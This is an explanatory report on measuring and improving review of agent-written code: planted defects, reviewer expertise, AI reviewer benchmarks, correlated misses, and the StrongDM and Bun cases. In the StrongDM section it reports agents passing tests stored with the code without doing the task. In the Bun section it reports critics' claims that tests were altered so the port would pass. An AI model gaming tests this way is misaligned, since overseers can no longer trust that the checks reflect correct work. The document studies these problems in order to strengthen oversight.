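A company can estimate *h* with Fagan's method, by dividing the number of defects reviewers find by the total found during and after review. If reviewers find 12 and users report 8 over the next six months, the estimate is 60%. But if another 20 are still undiscovered, the true figure is 30%. A team that plants the defects itself avoids this error because it knows how many there are.

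1. Collect realistic serious defects. The team's own past incidents are a good source, as are mistakes that agents have made in its code. Include things that are missing as well as things that are wrong, because most of the logic errors in the Aetna program were omissions.
2. Run each defective change through the usual automated checks, and use only those that pass. The human detection rate covers only what automated checks leave behind.
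3. Tell reviewers that the team will sometimes plant defects, without saying when. Keep a list of the planted changes, and set the system to block them from merging even if someone approves them.
4. Submit them as ordinary changes, of ordinary size, on ordinary days. If reviewers normally see an AI system's comments first, they should see them here too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers towards minor problems, so that they found more of those but no more of the severe ones.
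5. Count a defect as found only if the reviewer identifies it, or stops the change because of it. A request for a better variable name doesn't count.
6. Keep the results out of performance appraisals, as Fagan insisted for his inspections. Otherwise reviewers will concentrate on spotting the tests.

The estimate of *h* is the number of defects found divided by the number planted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers find 12 of 40. The estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 47%. In the original example, where an hour of reading costs $100, the saving per change would then be between about $80 and $230, so the team still couldn't be sure that reading saves more than it costs. To estimate *h* to within 5 percentage points, the team would need about 320 planted defects. Fewer are enough to show that reviewers catch very little. If they miss all of 30 planted defects,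 the 3/*n* rule puts *h* below about 10%.

These intervals assume that each planted defect is an independent trial. Reviewers vary widely in skill, so splitting 40 defects between two people gives a much less reliable estimate for a team of ten than giving four to each member. Defects in large and small changes also need separate counts. With 40 defects in each group, the team would usually detect a difference between catch rates of 60% and 30%, but not between 35% and 30%.

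Planting defects also distorts the measurement by making defects more common. Suppose ten reviewers each read ten changes a day, and the team plants a defect in one change out of 50. It will have its 40 results in 20 working days. But if only 0.2% of changes were defective before, defects are now eleven times as common, and reviewers who know about the scheme will probably read more carefully. The results will therefore tend to overstate *h* as it was before the planting began. Planting a defect in one change out of 500 would affect reviewers less but take 200 working days. A team might still keep the faster version running permanently, because it would make reviewers more careful and give them regular practice.

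The planted defects may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. An invented fault can stand out from the code around it, and reviewers may remember a fault taken from a famous incident. Replacing the defects regularly helps, as does asking a domain expert whether they resemble the mistakes agents now make.

Repeating the exercise every few months would answer the question that Yu and colleagues had to leave open, because a planted defect is wrong whether or not the agent has improved. If approvals rise while reviewers still catch 30% of comparable planted defects, the agent's changes have probably become better. If the share falls to 15%, the reviewers have become less effective, regardless of how the code has changed.

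## Choosing a reviewer with the right knowledge

The human detection rate, *h*, depends on who reads the change as well as how closely they read it. A team whose reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted defects should therefore look at which ones they caught. If they caught most of the logic slips but none of the overtime errors, adding a reviewer who knows payroll would probably help more than giving the current reviewers more time.

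### Four kinds of knowledge

Suppose an agent rewrites the payroll program's overtime calculation and adds a page where managers can search the results. The change passes its tests but contains four serious defects.

| Knowledge of | Defect it reveals | Why someone without it might approve the code |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | The loop that adds up a worker's shifts stops one short, so the last shift of the month goes unpaid | The pay rule is right, and the slip is a single character |
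| The codebase | The new code adds the night premium, but an older file already adds it, so workers get it twice | Each file looks correct by itself |
| Security | The search page puts whatever a manager types into a database command, so an attacker could type one that returns everyone's bank details | The page works for every honest user |
| The domain | The code starts a new overtime count at midnight, but the workers' contract counts each shift as a whole | The code matches its description |

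One person can have several of these kinds of knowledge. A developer who has maintained the payroll program for ten years knows programming and the codebase, and has probably picked up a lot about payroll. A skilled contractor starts out knowing only programming and perhaps security. The payroll manager may be unable to read code, but she can check whether the program calculates the right pay for a list of example shifts.

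This affects the choice of a second reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 serious defects get past the automated checks. Of these, 40 require knowledge of programming or the codebase to spot, 20 require knowledge of security, and 40 require knowledge of payroll. A developer who finds half of the programming and codebase defects and nothing else has an *h* of 20%. A second developer with the same background, who finds half of the ones the first missed in that group, adds 10 defects. A payroll specialist who finds half of the payroll defects adds 20, even if she finds nothing else. For a graphics library with few business rules, the second developer would be the better choice.

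### Familiarity with the codebase

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) examined about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. They first asked seven developers which comments on their own changes had been useful, then classified another 844 comments by hand and trained a program to classify the rest. The program relied mainly on whether the developer who wrote the change later edited the code within a line of the comment.

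Reviewers who had reviewed a file before made useful comments 65% to 71% of the time, depending on the project, compared with 32% to 37% for those who had not. The share of useful comments rose over roughly the first five reviews of a file, then levelled off at between 70% and 80%. Having edited the file also helped, though less. In the Bing project, the share was 11 percentage points higher for reviewers who had edited the file, but in Exchange it was only one point higher. It made no difference whether they had edited it once or ten times.

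Time at the company mattered mostly in the first year. In four of the five projects, the share of review comments that were useful rose by 5 to 10 percentage points over that year and then stayed fairly steady. Reviewers from the author's own team were not noticeably more useful than reviewers from other teams.

These figures suggest that a reviewer who has seen the file before is a better choice than one who is merely senior. They also suggest that a company can prepare a second reviewer for an important file by having them review it about five times, although people who keep returning to a file may have been better suited to it from the start.

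Like the other Microsoft figures, these are shares of comments, so the doubled share for experienced reviewers doesn't mean they catch twice as many defects. The measure also covers only usefulness to the author. If a newcomer asks why the code works as it does, her question counts as "not useful" even if the answer teaches her something.

### Security knowledge, and being told to use it

Experiments with planted flaws come closer to measuring detection. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security. Eighty received code with the payroll search page's flaw, which programmers call SQL injection. The other 66 received code that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense,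 a flaw an employee could exploit.

Of the 80 reviewers whose code contained the SQL injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who had the negative-number flaw. The paper's "seven times more likely" is a ratio of odds; the share of reviewers who found the flaw was about three times as high for SQL injection. Both flaws arise because the program doesn't check its input, and they have the same kind of fix. But textbooks cover SQL injection, whereas reviewers had to work out for themselves what a negative number would do.

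Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the negative number. Sixty people never found the flaw in their code, which for 45 of them was the negative number.

The code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people found. Finding the bug did not significantly predict finding the vulnerability. A company that picks security reviewers by their record on ordinary bugs may therefore pick the wrong people.

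Some of those who missed the flaw evidently had the knowledge to find it but weren't using it. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Less is More* by having 150 people review a 160-line feature for registering users. The code wrote passwords and email addresses to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. Of 33 reviewers given no security instructions, one found the leak into the log and seven noticed MD5. Of 41 told to look for security problems, 19 found the leak and 25 noticed MD5. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement, even with a seven-item list written for this change.

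The instruction raised detection of the leak from 3% to 46%, but more than half of the reviewers still missed it. Reviewers who missed MD5 most often said they lacked the knowledge or experience, whether or not the researchers had told them to look for security problems. The one person who found the leak without prompting worked at a bank that emails its staff about sensitive data in logs. One person is weak evidence, but a list of programming skills doesn't include this sort of knowledge. Two security engineers who tried the exercise beforehand found both flaws, though they also knew to look for security problems.

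Years of professional experience did not significantly predict detection in either experiment. A 2013 experiment that Braz and colleagues cite had a similar result. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between reviewers may have been how willing they were to report something as a vulnerability.

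Knowledge seems to help reviewers find a flaw when it is specific to that flaw and they have a reason to use it. Years of service are a poor substitute. A company can start by telling its existing reviewers which kind of defect to look for. This costs almost nothing, but the benefit will probably shrink as the instruction becomes routine. The company should also check whether reviewers who concentrate on security miss more defects of other kinds. *Less is More* couldn't detect this effect because the researchers had tried to remove every other fault from the code. Specialists are worth their higher cost mainly for flaws that reviewers miss even after being told to look for them.

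### An operator who could not read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who governed a platform that coding agents had written for a healthcare practice. The practice used the platform for note-taking, scheduling and payroll. The operator could not have built it herself and could not realistically read all the code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and compared her account with six months of project records.

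The operator described the feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan. The agent wrote the code, and the project's tests ran. A second agent, which had not seen the first agent's conversation, reviewed the change. The operator then tried the feature in staging, a private copy of the system, and nothing reached the live platform until she approved it. The agents had no access to live data. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question and compared their answers.

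When someone confirmed a problem, the agent fixed it, searched for similar ones elsewhere, and proposed a lesson for a rulebook that it reread at the start of every session. She decided which lessons to keep. She told the interviewers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and the project checked its tests by deliberately recreating a fault to see whether they failed.

This arrangement worked well for anything she could see. She could open a page in staging, go through the steps and tell whether it did what she had intended. She could not see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had run to the end, and had to rely on other software to tell her. The clearest failures were in these hidden parts:

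- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running, and no alarm went off.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

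Trying out pages in staging would not have revealed any of these, however carefully or long the operator did it. An engineer used to running live systems might have asked on the first day to see someone restore a backup onto an empty machine. That experience is arguably a fifth kind of knowledge, since many good programmers lack it. The operator's own knowledge was valuable but did not cover this.

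This case shows that a person who can't read the code can still govern a working platform and discover that some of her safeguards are broken. A single case can't show how often such platforms fail, or whether her method led to fewer defects than another would have. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim to show either, and they don't claim that the platform was secure or complied with health-privacy law.

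The pattern of failures is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Ferris and Bonilla searched the records for incidents in which a check had given incomplete or misleading evidence. Such incidents will mostly concern things that people can see only through checks, so the hidden parts were bound to feature heavily. The researchers acknowledge that the account may be too favourable because the operator had helped to design the safeguards. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code came from the same model family, and if both overlooked a security hole, the records might not mention it.

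The project compared its checks with four outside lists of security concerns and found that the checks covered 69 of the 84 items. That is a respectable result for someone without training, but it shows only that checks existed for those 69 items, not that the checks worked.

At a company in a similar position, the operator can list everything the software must do that she can't observe herself, such as keeping backups, restricting access and recording who changed what. An engineer can then spend a few days testing those items without reading the whole codebase.

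### When a person improves on the machine

The operator could contribute because she knew what the practice wanted. When the AI system is already better at the task than a person, adding that person can make the result worse.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task, which matters for choosing reviewers. The combination outperformed both when the person was better, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better.

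Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task.

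For the 2026 analysis, AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They describe the finding about divided work as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Both analyses average over very different tasks, so neither gives a figure for code review. But they found the same general pattern in almost entirely separate sets of experiments, which makes it hard to dismiss.

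It may seem odd that a second pair of eyes could make a check worse. If either the AI reviewer or the person can block a change, the two together catch at least as many defects as the AI reviewer alone. The loss comes when the person can overrule the AI reviewer. Suppose all the automated detection, *a*, comes from an AI reviewer, and let *w* be the share of its correct warnings that the person wrongly dismisses. The share of serious defects that the two catch together is

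*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The person improves on the machine only if the defects she adds outnumber the ones she lets back in:

(1 − *a*)*h* > *aw*

With *h* at 30% and *a* at 50%, she improves on the machine as long as she dismisses fewer than 30% of its correct warnings. If *a* rises to 80%, that limit falls to 7.5%. So as AI reviewers improve, a person who can overrule them needs better judgement just to avoid doing harm.

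If reviewers could not dismiss any warnings, false alarms would block good changes. It would be better to let each reviewer dismiss only the warnings they know enough to judge. The payroll specialist could dismiss a warning about overtime rules, but a warning about database commands would go to someone who knows security. The payroll specialist would spend her reading time on the contract rules that the AI reviewer gets wrong, where her *h* is highest.

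### Whether reviewers stay able to review

Many reviewers learned what they know by writing code. If agents take over the writing, today's reviewers may lose some of that knowledge, and future reviewers may never gain it.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 computer science students as they built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at the full files, then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

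The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on the questions. They were also little better at adding features, although they started with better code. Among students who did equally well on the first task, those who had used the agent did worse at adding features.

How the students reviewed the agent's edits seemed to affect their scores. The six who let edits through automatically answered about 62% of the questions correctly, and the seven who accepted edits file by file answered about 78%. The groups were small, though, and the students who reviewed file by file already knew more about web programming. Even they scored below the average for students who had written the code themselves.

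Among the students who used the agent, those with more prior skill still understood their code better, but their code worked no better. A manager who looked only at the finished page could not have told which students understood the code behind it.

The experiment exaggerates the problem for reviewers in some respects. Several questions tested memory, while a reviewer can look at the code. The students didn't know they would have to answer questions, so they had little reason to study what the agent wrote. The agent's users also showed no clear deficit on one type of question, predicting how the page would behave after a particular edit, and this type is the most like code review.

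In a trial, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 software developers learn a new programming library, with or without AI help. Those with AI help did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

Other trials suggest that the damage depends on how people use the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin found a similar difference between developers who engaged with the material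 and those who delegated. In both trials, people chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have asked more questions.

None of these trials tested whether experienced reviewers can still review well after a year or more without writing code, and there are hints in both directions. At Microsoft, having reviewed a file was associated with a bigger rise in useful comments than having edited it, which suggests that reading can maintain knowledge of a codebase. But those reviewers were developers at a time when people wrote all the code. In the holiday-code experiment, Braz and colleagues found that people who said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing code were more likely to spot one as reviewers, but saying they did so while reviewing did not significantly predict success.

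The four kinds of knowledge probably fade at different rates. After a year without programming, an experienced developer will probably still recognise a loop that stops one iteration early. Her knowledge of the codebase is likely to go out of date sooner, because agents keep changing the code. Security knowledge goes out of date even for people who use it, because attackers find new methods. Payroll knowledge comes from doing payroll, so handing the coding to agents doesn't directly erode it.

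Junior developers are the harder case because they have little knowledge to preserve. If a company will need someone in 2036 who can tell why two files both add the night premium, it has to let somebody learn that codebase before then. If the results from the learning trials carry over to ordinary work, junior developers may learn more by asking an agent to explain the code than by asking it for a finished change.

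Practice takes up existing reviewers' time, but a small benefit may be enough to cover its cost. Suppose a reviewer spends one working day in ten writing code by hand and the rest reviewing. Each hour of review then costs about $111 instead of $100. In the original example, every percentage point of *h* saves $5 per change, so the practice is worthwhile if it prevents a fall in *h* of just over 2 points, even if the company uses none of the code she writes. Few teams could plant enough defects to measure a fall that small, so most teams would have to decide whether to schedule practice days without knowing whether they work.

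## Using automated checks in place of human reading

A team with too few knowledgeable reviewers can try to rely on them less by raising the automated detection rate, *a*. This rate combines the results of several kinds of check that fail in different ways, although the earlier examples treated it as a single number.

### What each check can establish

| Check | What it takes in | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
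|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program, some inputs and the expected answers | The program gives those answers for those inputs | Inputs nobody chose, and wrong expected answers |
| Comparison with a reference implementation | The new program, a trusted older one and the same inputs for both | The two programs behave alike on those inputs | Faults in the older program, and any new feature |
| Static analysis | The code, without running it, and a set of rules | The tool found no breach of its rules | Code that follows every rule and does the wrong thing |
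| Automated review | The change, its description and often the rest of the code | An AI system reported no problem | Flaws the system doesn't recognise, and requirements nobody gave it |
| Formal proof | The code and a mathematical statement of what it must do | The code satisfies the statement for every input the statement covers | Errors and gaps in the statement |
| Staged release with rollback | Live use by a few users at first | The measured signs of trouble did not rise for those users | Quiet errors, rare inputs and harm that nobody can undo |

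Tests can show that software meets a modest reliability target, but not the strictest ones. Someone also has to supply the right answers for them. Comparing the software with a reference implementation avoids that work. The payroll company could run its old and new programs on last year's shift records and compare every payslip, which would expose any new error that changed somebody's pay. But if the old program underpays some workers because it splits shifts at midnight, the new one has to underpay them too in order to pass. Once the company fixes that bug in the new program, the payslips should differ, and someone who knows payroll has to judge whether each difference is correct.

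Static analysis uses few enough resources to run on every change, and it can find every instance of some kinds of mistake, such as a forbidden command. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, point out that such tools find only what someone has programmed them to find. These tools miss flaws that depend on context, such as who has permission to see which records.

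A formal proof covers inputs that no tester would think of, but it establishes only the property that the programmer stated. A programmer might prove that, for every possible shift, the payroll program loses no hours when it splits the shift. The night workers could still lose their overtime, because the proof covers hours but not pay rates. Stating all the overtime rules mathematically might take as much care as writing the program.

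With a staged release, the company might give the new version to one site first and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Rare faults are more likely to be missed this way. If the site has 300 payslips, a fault that affects 1% of payslips has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 has only a 26% chance. Someone also has to notice the wrong payslip. Restoring the old version stops further errors but can't undo a leak of private records.

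### Who decides what is correct

All six checks need a person to decide what the software should do, whether by supplying the expected answers, choosing the old program to trust, or setting the error rate that triggers a rollback. The checks can still save a lot of work, because one decision can serve many changes. Suppose the payroll manager spends two days working out the correct pay for 40 awkward shifts, which costs $1,600. If the company runs those examples on its next 800 changes, they cost $2 per change, compared with $100 for an hour of reading.

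A check may also measure a proxy, something related to the goal but easier to measure. For example, a team might track the share of its code that the tests run, although a test can run a line without checking its result. In the healthcare case, monitors confirmed that backup steps had happened but not that anyone could restore the data.

Agents can write the specification too, but they may derive it from the code it is supposed to check. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 language models either a correct or a faulty version of a program and had them write tests. On one set of short exercises, the tests caught 87.4% of bugs when the model was given correct code and 75.0% when it was given faulty code. On 41 examples from real projects, the figures were 13.5% and 7.1%.

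Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date. The underlying problem is harder to outgrow, because a model that has only the code to go on can't always tell a deliberate rule from a mistake. Giving the models a written description of the task improved bug detection by 34%. Huang and colleagues conclude that model-written tests work better for protecting mature code from later breakage than for checking new code, where they may "bake in" errors. (The models were less easily misled by faulty code they had written themselves, which is the opposite of what one might expect.)

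AI reviewers have a similar problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself, because it has no record of what the requester intended. In one task from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both said that it worked as intended. If an agent writes the code, the comment and the description, a reviewer also needs the original request and preferably some answers from people who know what the software should do, such as the payroll department.

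### How much AI reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, has the most detailed recent measurements. (A "lights-off" factory runs without people.) The researchers collected 1,000 changes, each containing a known bug, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs before the changes merged. The other half had merged and were fixed later. Review agents examined each original change without being told that it contained a bug, and succeeded if one of their top five findings matched the bug.

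The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found only after merging, or 71.9% overall. Five months earlier, the best agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and found 47.7%. A review with Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. The 64.2% is more impressive because whatever review the projects did had missed all of those bugs.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from one large company's private code. In the open-source projects, a reviewer could see 46.1% of the bugs by reading the change alone, compared with 22.8% in the company's code. That difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop in performance. The open-source code may also have been in the models' training data, while the private code was not. For a company with its own large codebase, the result on private code is probably the better guide.

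Agents that missed a bug had usually opened the file containing it. Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of steps. Giving an agent access to more files won't necessarily help if it already opens the right one but doesn't recognise the fault.

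Other benchmarks give much lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest agent found only about a third of known defects. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), agents identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The second benchmark measures agreement with reviewers, so agents got no credit for real bugs the reviewers had missed. Results also depend heavily on the model. Even in the Microsoft-led benchmark, a small older model found only 23.0% of the bugs discovered after merging. Any published figure may therefore be a poor estimate of a team's own *a*.

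Security results vary just as widely. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, who work at Airbnb, took 40 real vulnerabilities from the company's records and gave agents the changes that had introduced them. GPT-5.5 found 52.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 12 of the 40 changes without opening any files, mostly because the changes were small and looked harmless. All three models had instructions to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm, so the results partly reflect those instructions.

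Reviewing one change at a time can also miss flaws that two changes create together. One change might add unsafe code that is switched off, and a later one might switch it on. The Airbnb researchers excluded such cases because neither change alone caused the flaw.

These percentages also leave out false alarms. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per review in the open-source tests, and the researchers checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. The others may have been real problems or false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. According to *CR-Bench-v2*, engineers who use review agents report that noisy comments reduce their productivity and slow adoption.

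### When two checks miss the same defects

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of serious defects. If they fail independently, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so together they miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

But if the second check shares half of the first one's blind spots, it misses half of what the first missed, and together they miss

0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

That is two and a half times as many escaped defects, although each check is as accurate as before. If the two checks miss exactly the same defects, they miss 20% together and the second adds nothing. Testing each check separately won't show which case applies, so a team has to run both on the same defects and record which ones each check finds. It can do this with the planted defects it uses to measure *h*.

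The open-source benchmark was built so that human reviewers had caught half of its bugs and missed the other half. As a reviewer, Claude Opus 5 misses 28.1% of all the bugs. If these misses were independent, about 14% of the bugs would escape both, but 17.9% do. People and the agent therefore miss the same bugs moderately more often than they would by chance.

The same figures give a rough value for the human detection rate, *h*. Of every 100 bugs, the agent misses about 28, and people had caught about 10 of those, or 36%. If the AI reviewer is the only automated check in the original worked example, *a* is 71.9%. With *h* at 36%, an hour of reading then saves about $102 per change, barely more than its $100 cost. The actual saving could be lower, because the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody ever found and includes some that aren't serious.

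A second AI reviewer is cheaper than a person, but it may be more likely to miss the errors the first one missed. The simplest precaution is to start the review in a new conversation, so that the model doesn't treat the code as its own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui with 14 openly available models. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors seemed to come from elsewhere. These models did not use extended reasoning, so the effect may be weaker in current agents.

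A different model might be an even more independent reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The two reviews by the same model also overlapped more. Both found 52.2% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

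The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code; the others were tutorials and presentation scripts. The mixed pair's advantage also depends on same-model reviews whose records Song describes as unverified. He excluded one other set of same-model reviews because he couldn't confirm that the records were unedited model output.

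*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found no advantage in using different models for review. One review by GPT-5.6-Sol caught 65.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging. When a coordinating agent combined three reviews, they caught 68.0% if all three came from that model and 66.8% if they came from different models. The coordinating agent may have discarded some good findings, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from mixing models.

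The benefit of a second review also depends on which model wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own drafts but Claude Opus 4.7 did not, probably because Claude had already corrected most of the errors that a review would find. The reviewers could rewrite the code, and in one case a reviewer replaced correct logic with a version that failed the hidden tests. A team that lets a reviewing agent edit code should therefore rerun all the other checks afterwards.

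Better models may not make more independent errors. Song cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors. If a company replaces both its writing and reviewing models with better ones, each may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the reviewing model may catch a smaller share of the writing model's mistakes.

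### StrongDM's scenarios

StrongDM, the security company whose rules forbid human code review, has gone further than most in replacing human readers with automated checks. Its chief technology officer, who started the three-person team in July 2025, describes the method in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). People write specifications, and agents write the code and revise it until it passes the checks.

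The team began with ordinary tests, but McCarthy found that agents could pass tests stored with the code without doing the task being tested. The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. An AI system judges the results. The team's main measure is "satisfaction", the share of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

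StrongDM's software works with services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive, which limit how often a program can call them. So the team had agents build imitations of six services, including these three. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, reports that the agents worked from each service's public documentation and the popular code libraries that programs use to connect to it, and aimed to make each imitation fully compatible with those libraries. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

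A few hours of this testing could show that software meets a modest reliability target, if the scenarios resemble real use, the imitations behave like the real services and the AI judge is right. All three are open to doubt. For example, if an agent misreads Slack's documentation when it builds the imitation, another agent may misread it the same way when it writes the program.

There is very little independent evidence about the quality of the resulting software. Willison, a software developer, visited in October 2025 and was impressed by the working demonstrations he saw. But neither he nor McCarthy gives a defect rate, a record of incidents or a comparison with reviewed code. Outsiders could examine the one substantial program StrongDM has released, which has about 32,000 lines of code. The company's security product, which manages who can access what, would be the more important test.

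The method is also expensive. McCarthy says a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use has room for improvement. At the $100 an hour used in the earlier examples, $1,000 would pay for ten hours of human reading. However, the AI spending covers writing the code as well as checking it.

### The port of Bun

The other well-known case, the rewrite of Bun, had a much better specification because the software already existed. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026) explains why the team wanted to leave Zig, the language Bun was originally written in. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The team already ran automated memory checks on every change and fed the program random inputs around the clock, but it still had to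 review every use of memory very carefully. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so moving to Rust would replace some of that reading with static analysis.

Agents ported 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, according to *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Jarred Sumner, who leads the Bun project, ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One agent wrote code, two others looked for errors and another made the corrections. Sumner estimated the cost at about $165,000 at list prices, and thought the port would have taken three developers about a year by hand.

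The port of Bun from Zig to Rust came to about 780,000 lines of Rust, according to Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní*. At 150 lines an hour, the rate of Fagan's systems inspections, one person would need 5,200 hours to read it. At $100 an hour, that would cost $520,000, more than three times what it cost to write the port. Having people read all of it carefully would have removed most of the reason for using agents.

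The team relied on several other checks instead. It kept the Rust code close to the Zig original so that people or agents could compare the two. The new version passed the existing tests on six platforms before it was merged in May, and the team says it did not remove or skip any of them. Anthropic's Claude Code then used the Rust version before the stable release in August, and this early use served as a staged release. The team also ran 11 rounds of security checks after the port.

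These checks missed 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before and then broke, which the team acknowledged and says it has fixed. About 4% of the Rust code, or roughly 27,000 lines, is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't verify all uses of memory, so memory errors can still occur there. But the compiler now checks most of the code, and the markings show where people should look, so Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* goes too far in taking these sections as a sign that the port failed to deliver the safety it promised.

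Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* also reports critics' claims that some tests were altered so that the Rust version would pass, and that users found faults the Zig version didn't have. Altering tests wouldn't contradict the team's statement, since an altered test is neither removed nor skipped. Some alterations may have been legitimate, for instance if a test depended on a detail of the Zig code. But each one weakens the claim that the new program passed the old program's tests, so someone should examine every altered test even if nobody reads the rest of the port.

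The best outside check is the test suite for Node.js, an older program whose behaviour Bun aims to match. People outside the Bun team wrote these tests. In its announcement of version 1.4, Bun (2026) reports passing 403 of 415 Node.js tests for handling web requests, but only 28 of 81 for the feature that runs tests. The Bun team ran the tests itself, but outsiders can repeat them because the code is public. The results measure compatibility with Node.js and reflect months of other improvements, so they don't measure the quality of the port alone.

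Other evidence is harder to interpret. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 issues fixed in the October release, but the total doesn't show how many came from the port. Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests shortly before version 1.4 appeared, which suggests a backlog but is little evidence of faults. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) strongly criticises the original Zig code. Kelley created Zig, so he has an interest in the dispute, but if he is right, a faithful port will have copied some of the original's weaknesses. None of these accounts compares how often Bun failed before and after the port.

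Bun is good evidence that agents can translate a large program into something people can use, without anyone reading all of it. It is much weaker evidence about new software. The agents had half a million lines of working code where they could look up almost anything about what the program should do. An agent that adds a new overtime rule to the payroll program has only the request and whatever else people have written down.

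### Monperrus's case against mandatory review

Monperrus argued in June 2026 that coding agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. He claims that agents can serve every goal of review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge, faster and at lower cost. He also claims that requiring people to review agents' code gives no real assurance, because agents write plausible code faster than people can examine it, so reviewers become a bottleneck and approve changes they haven't understood.

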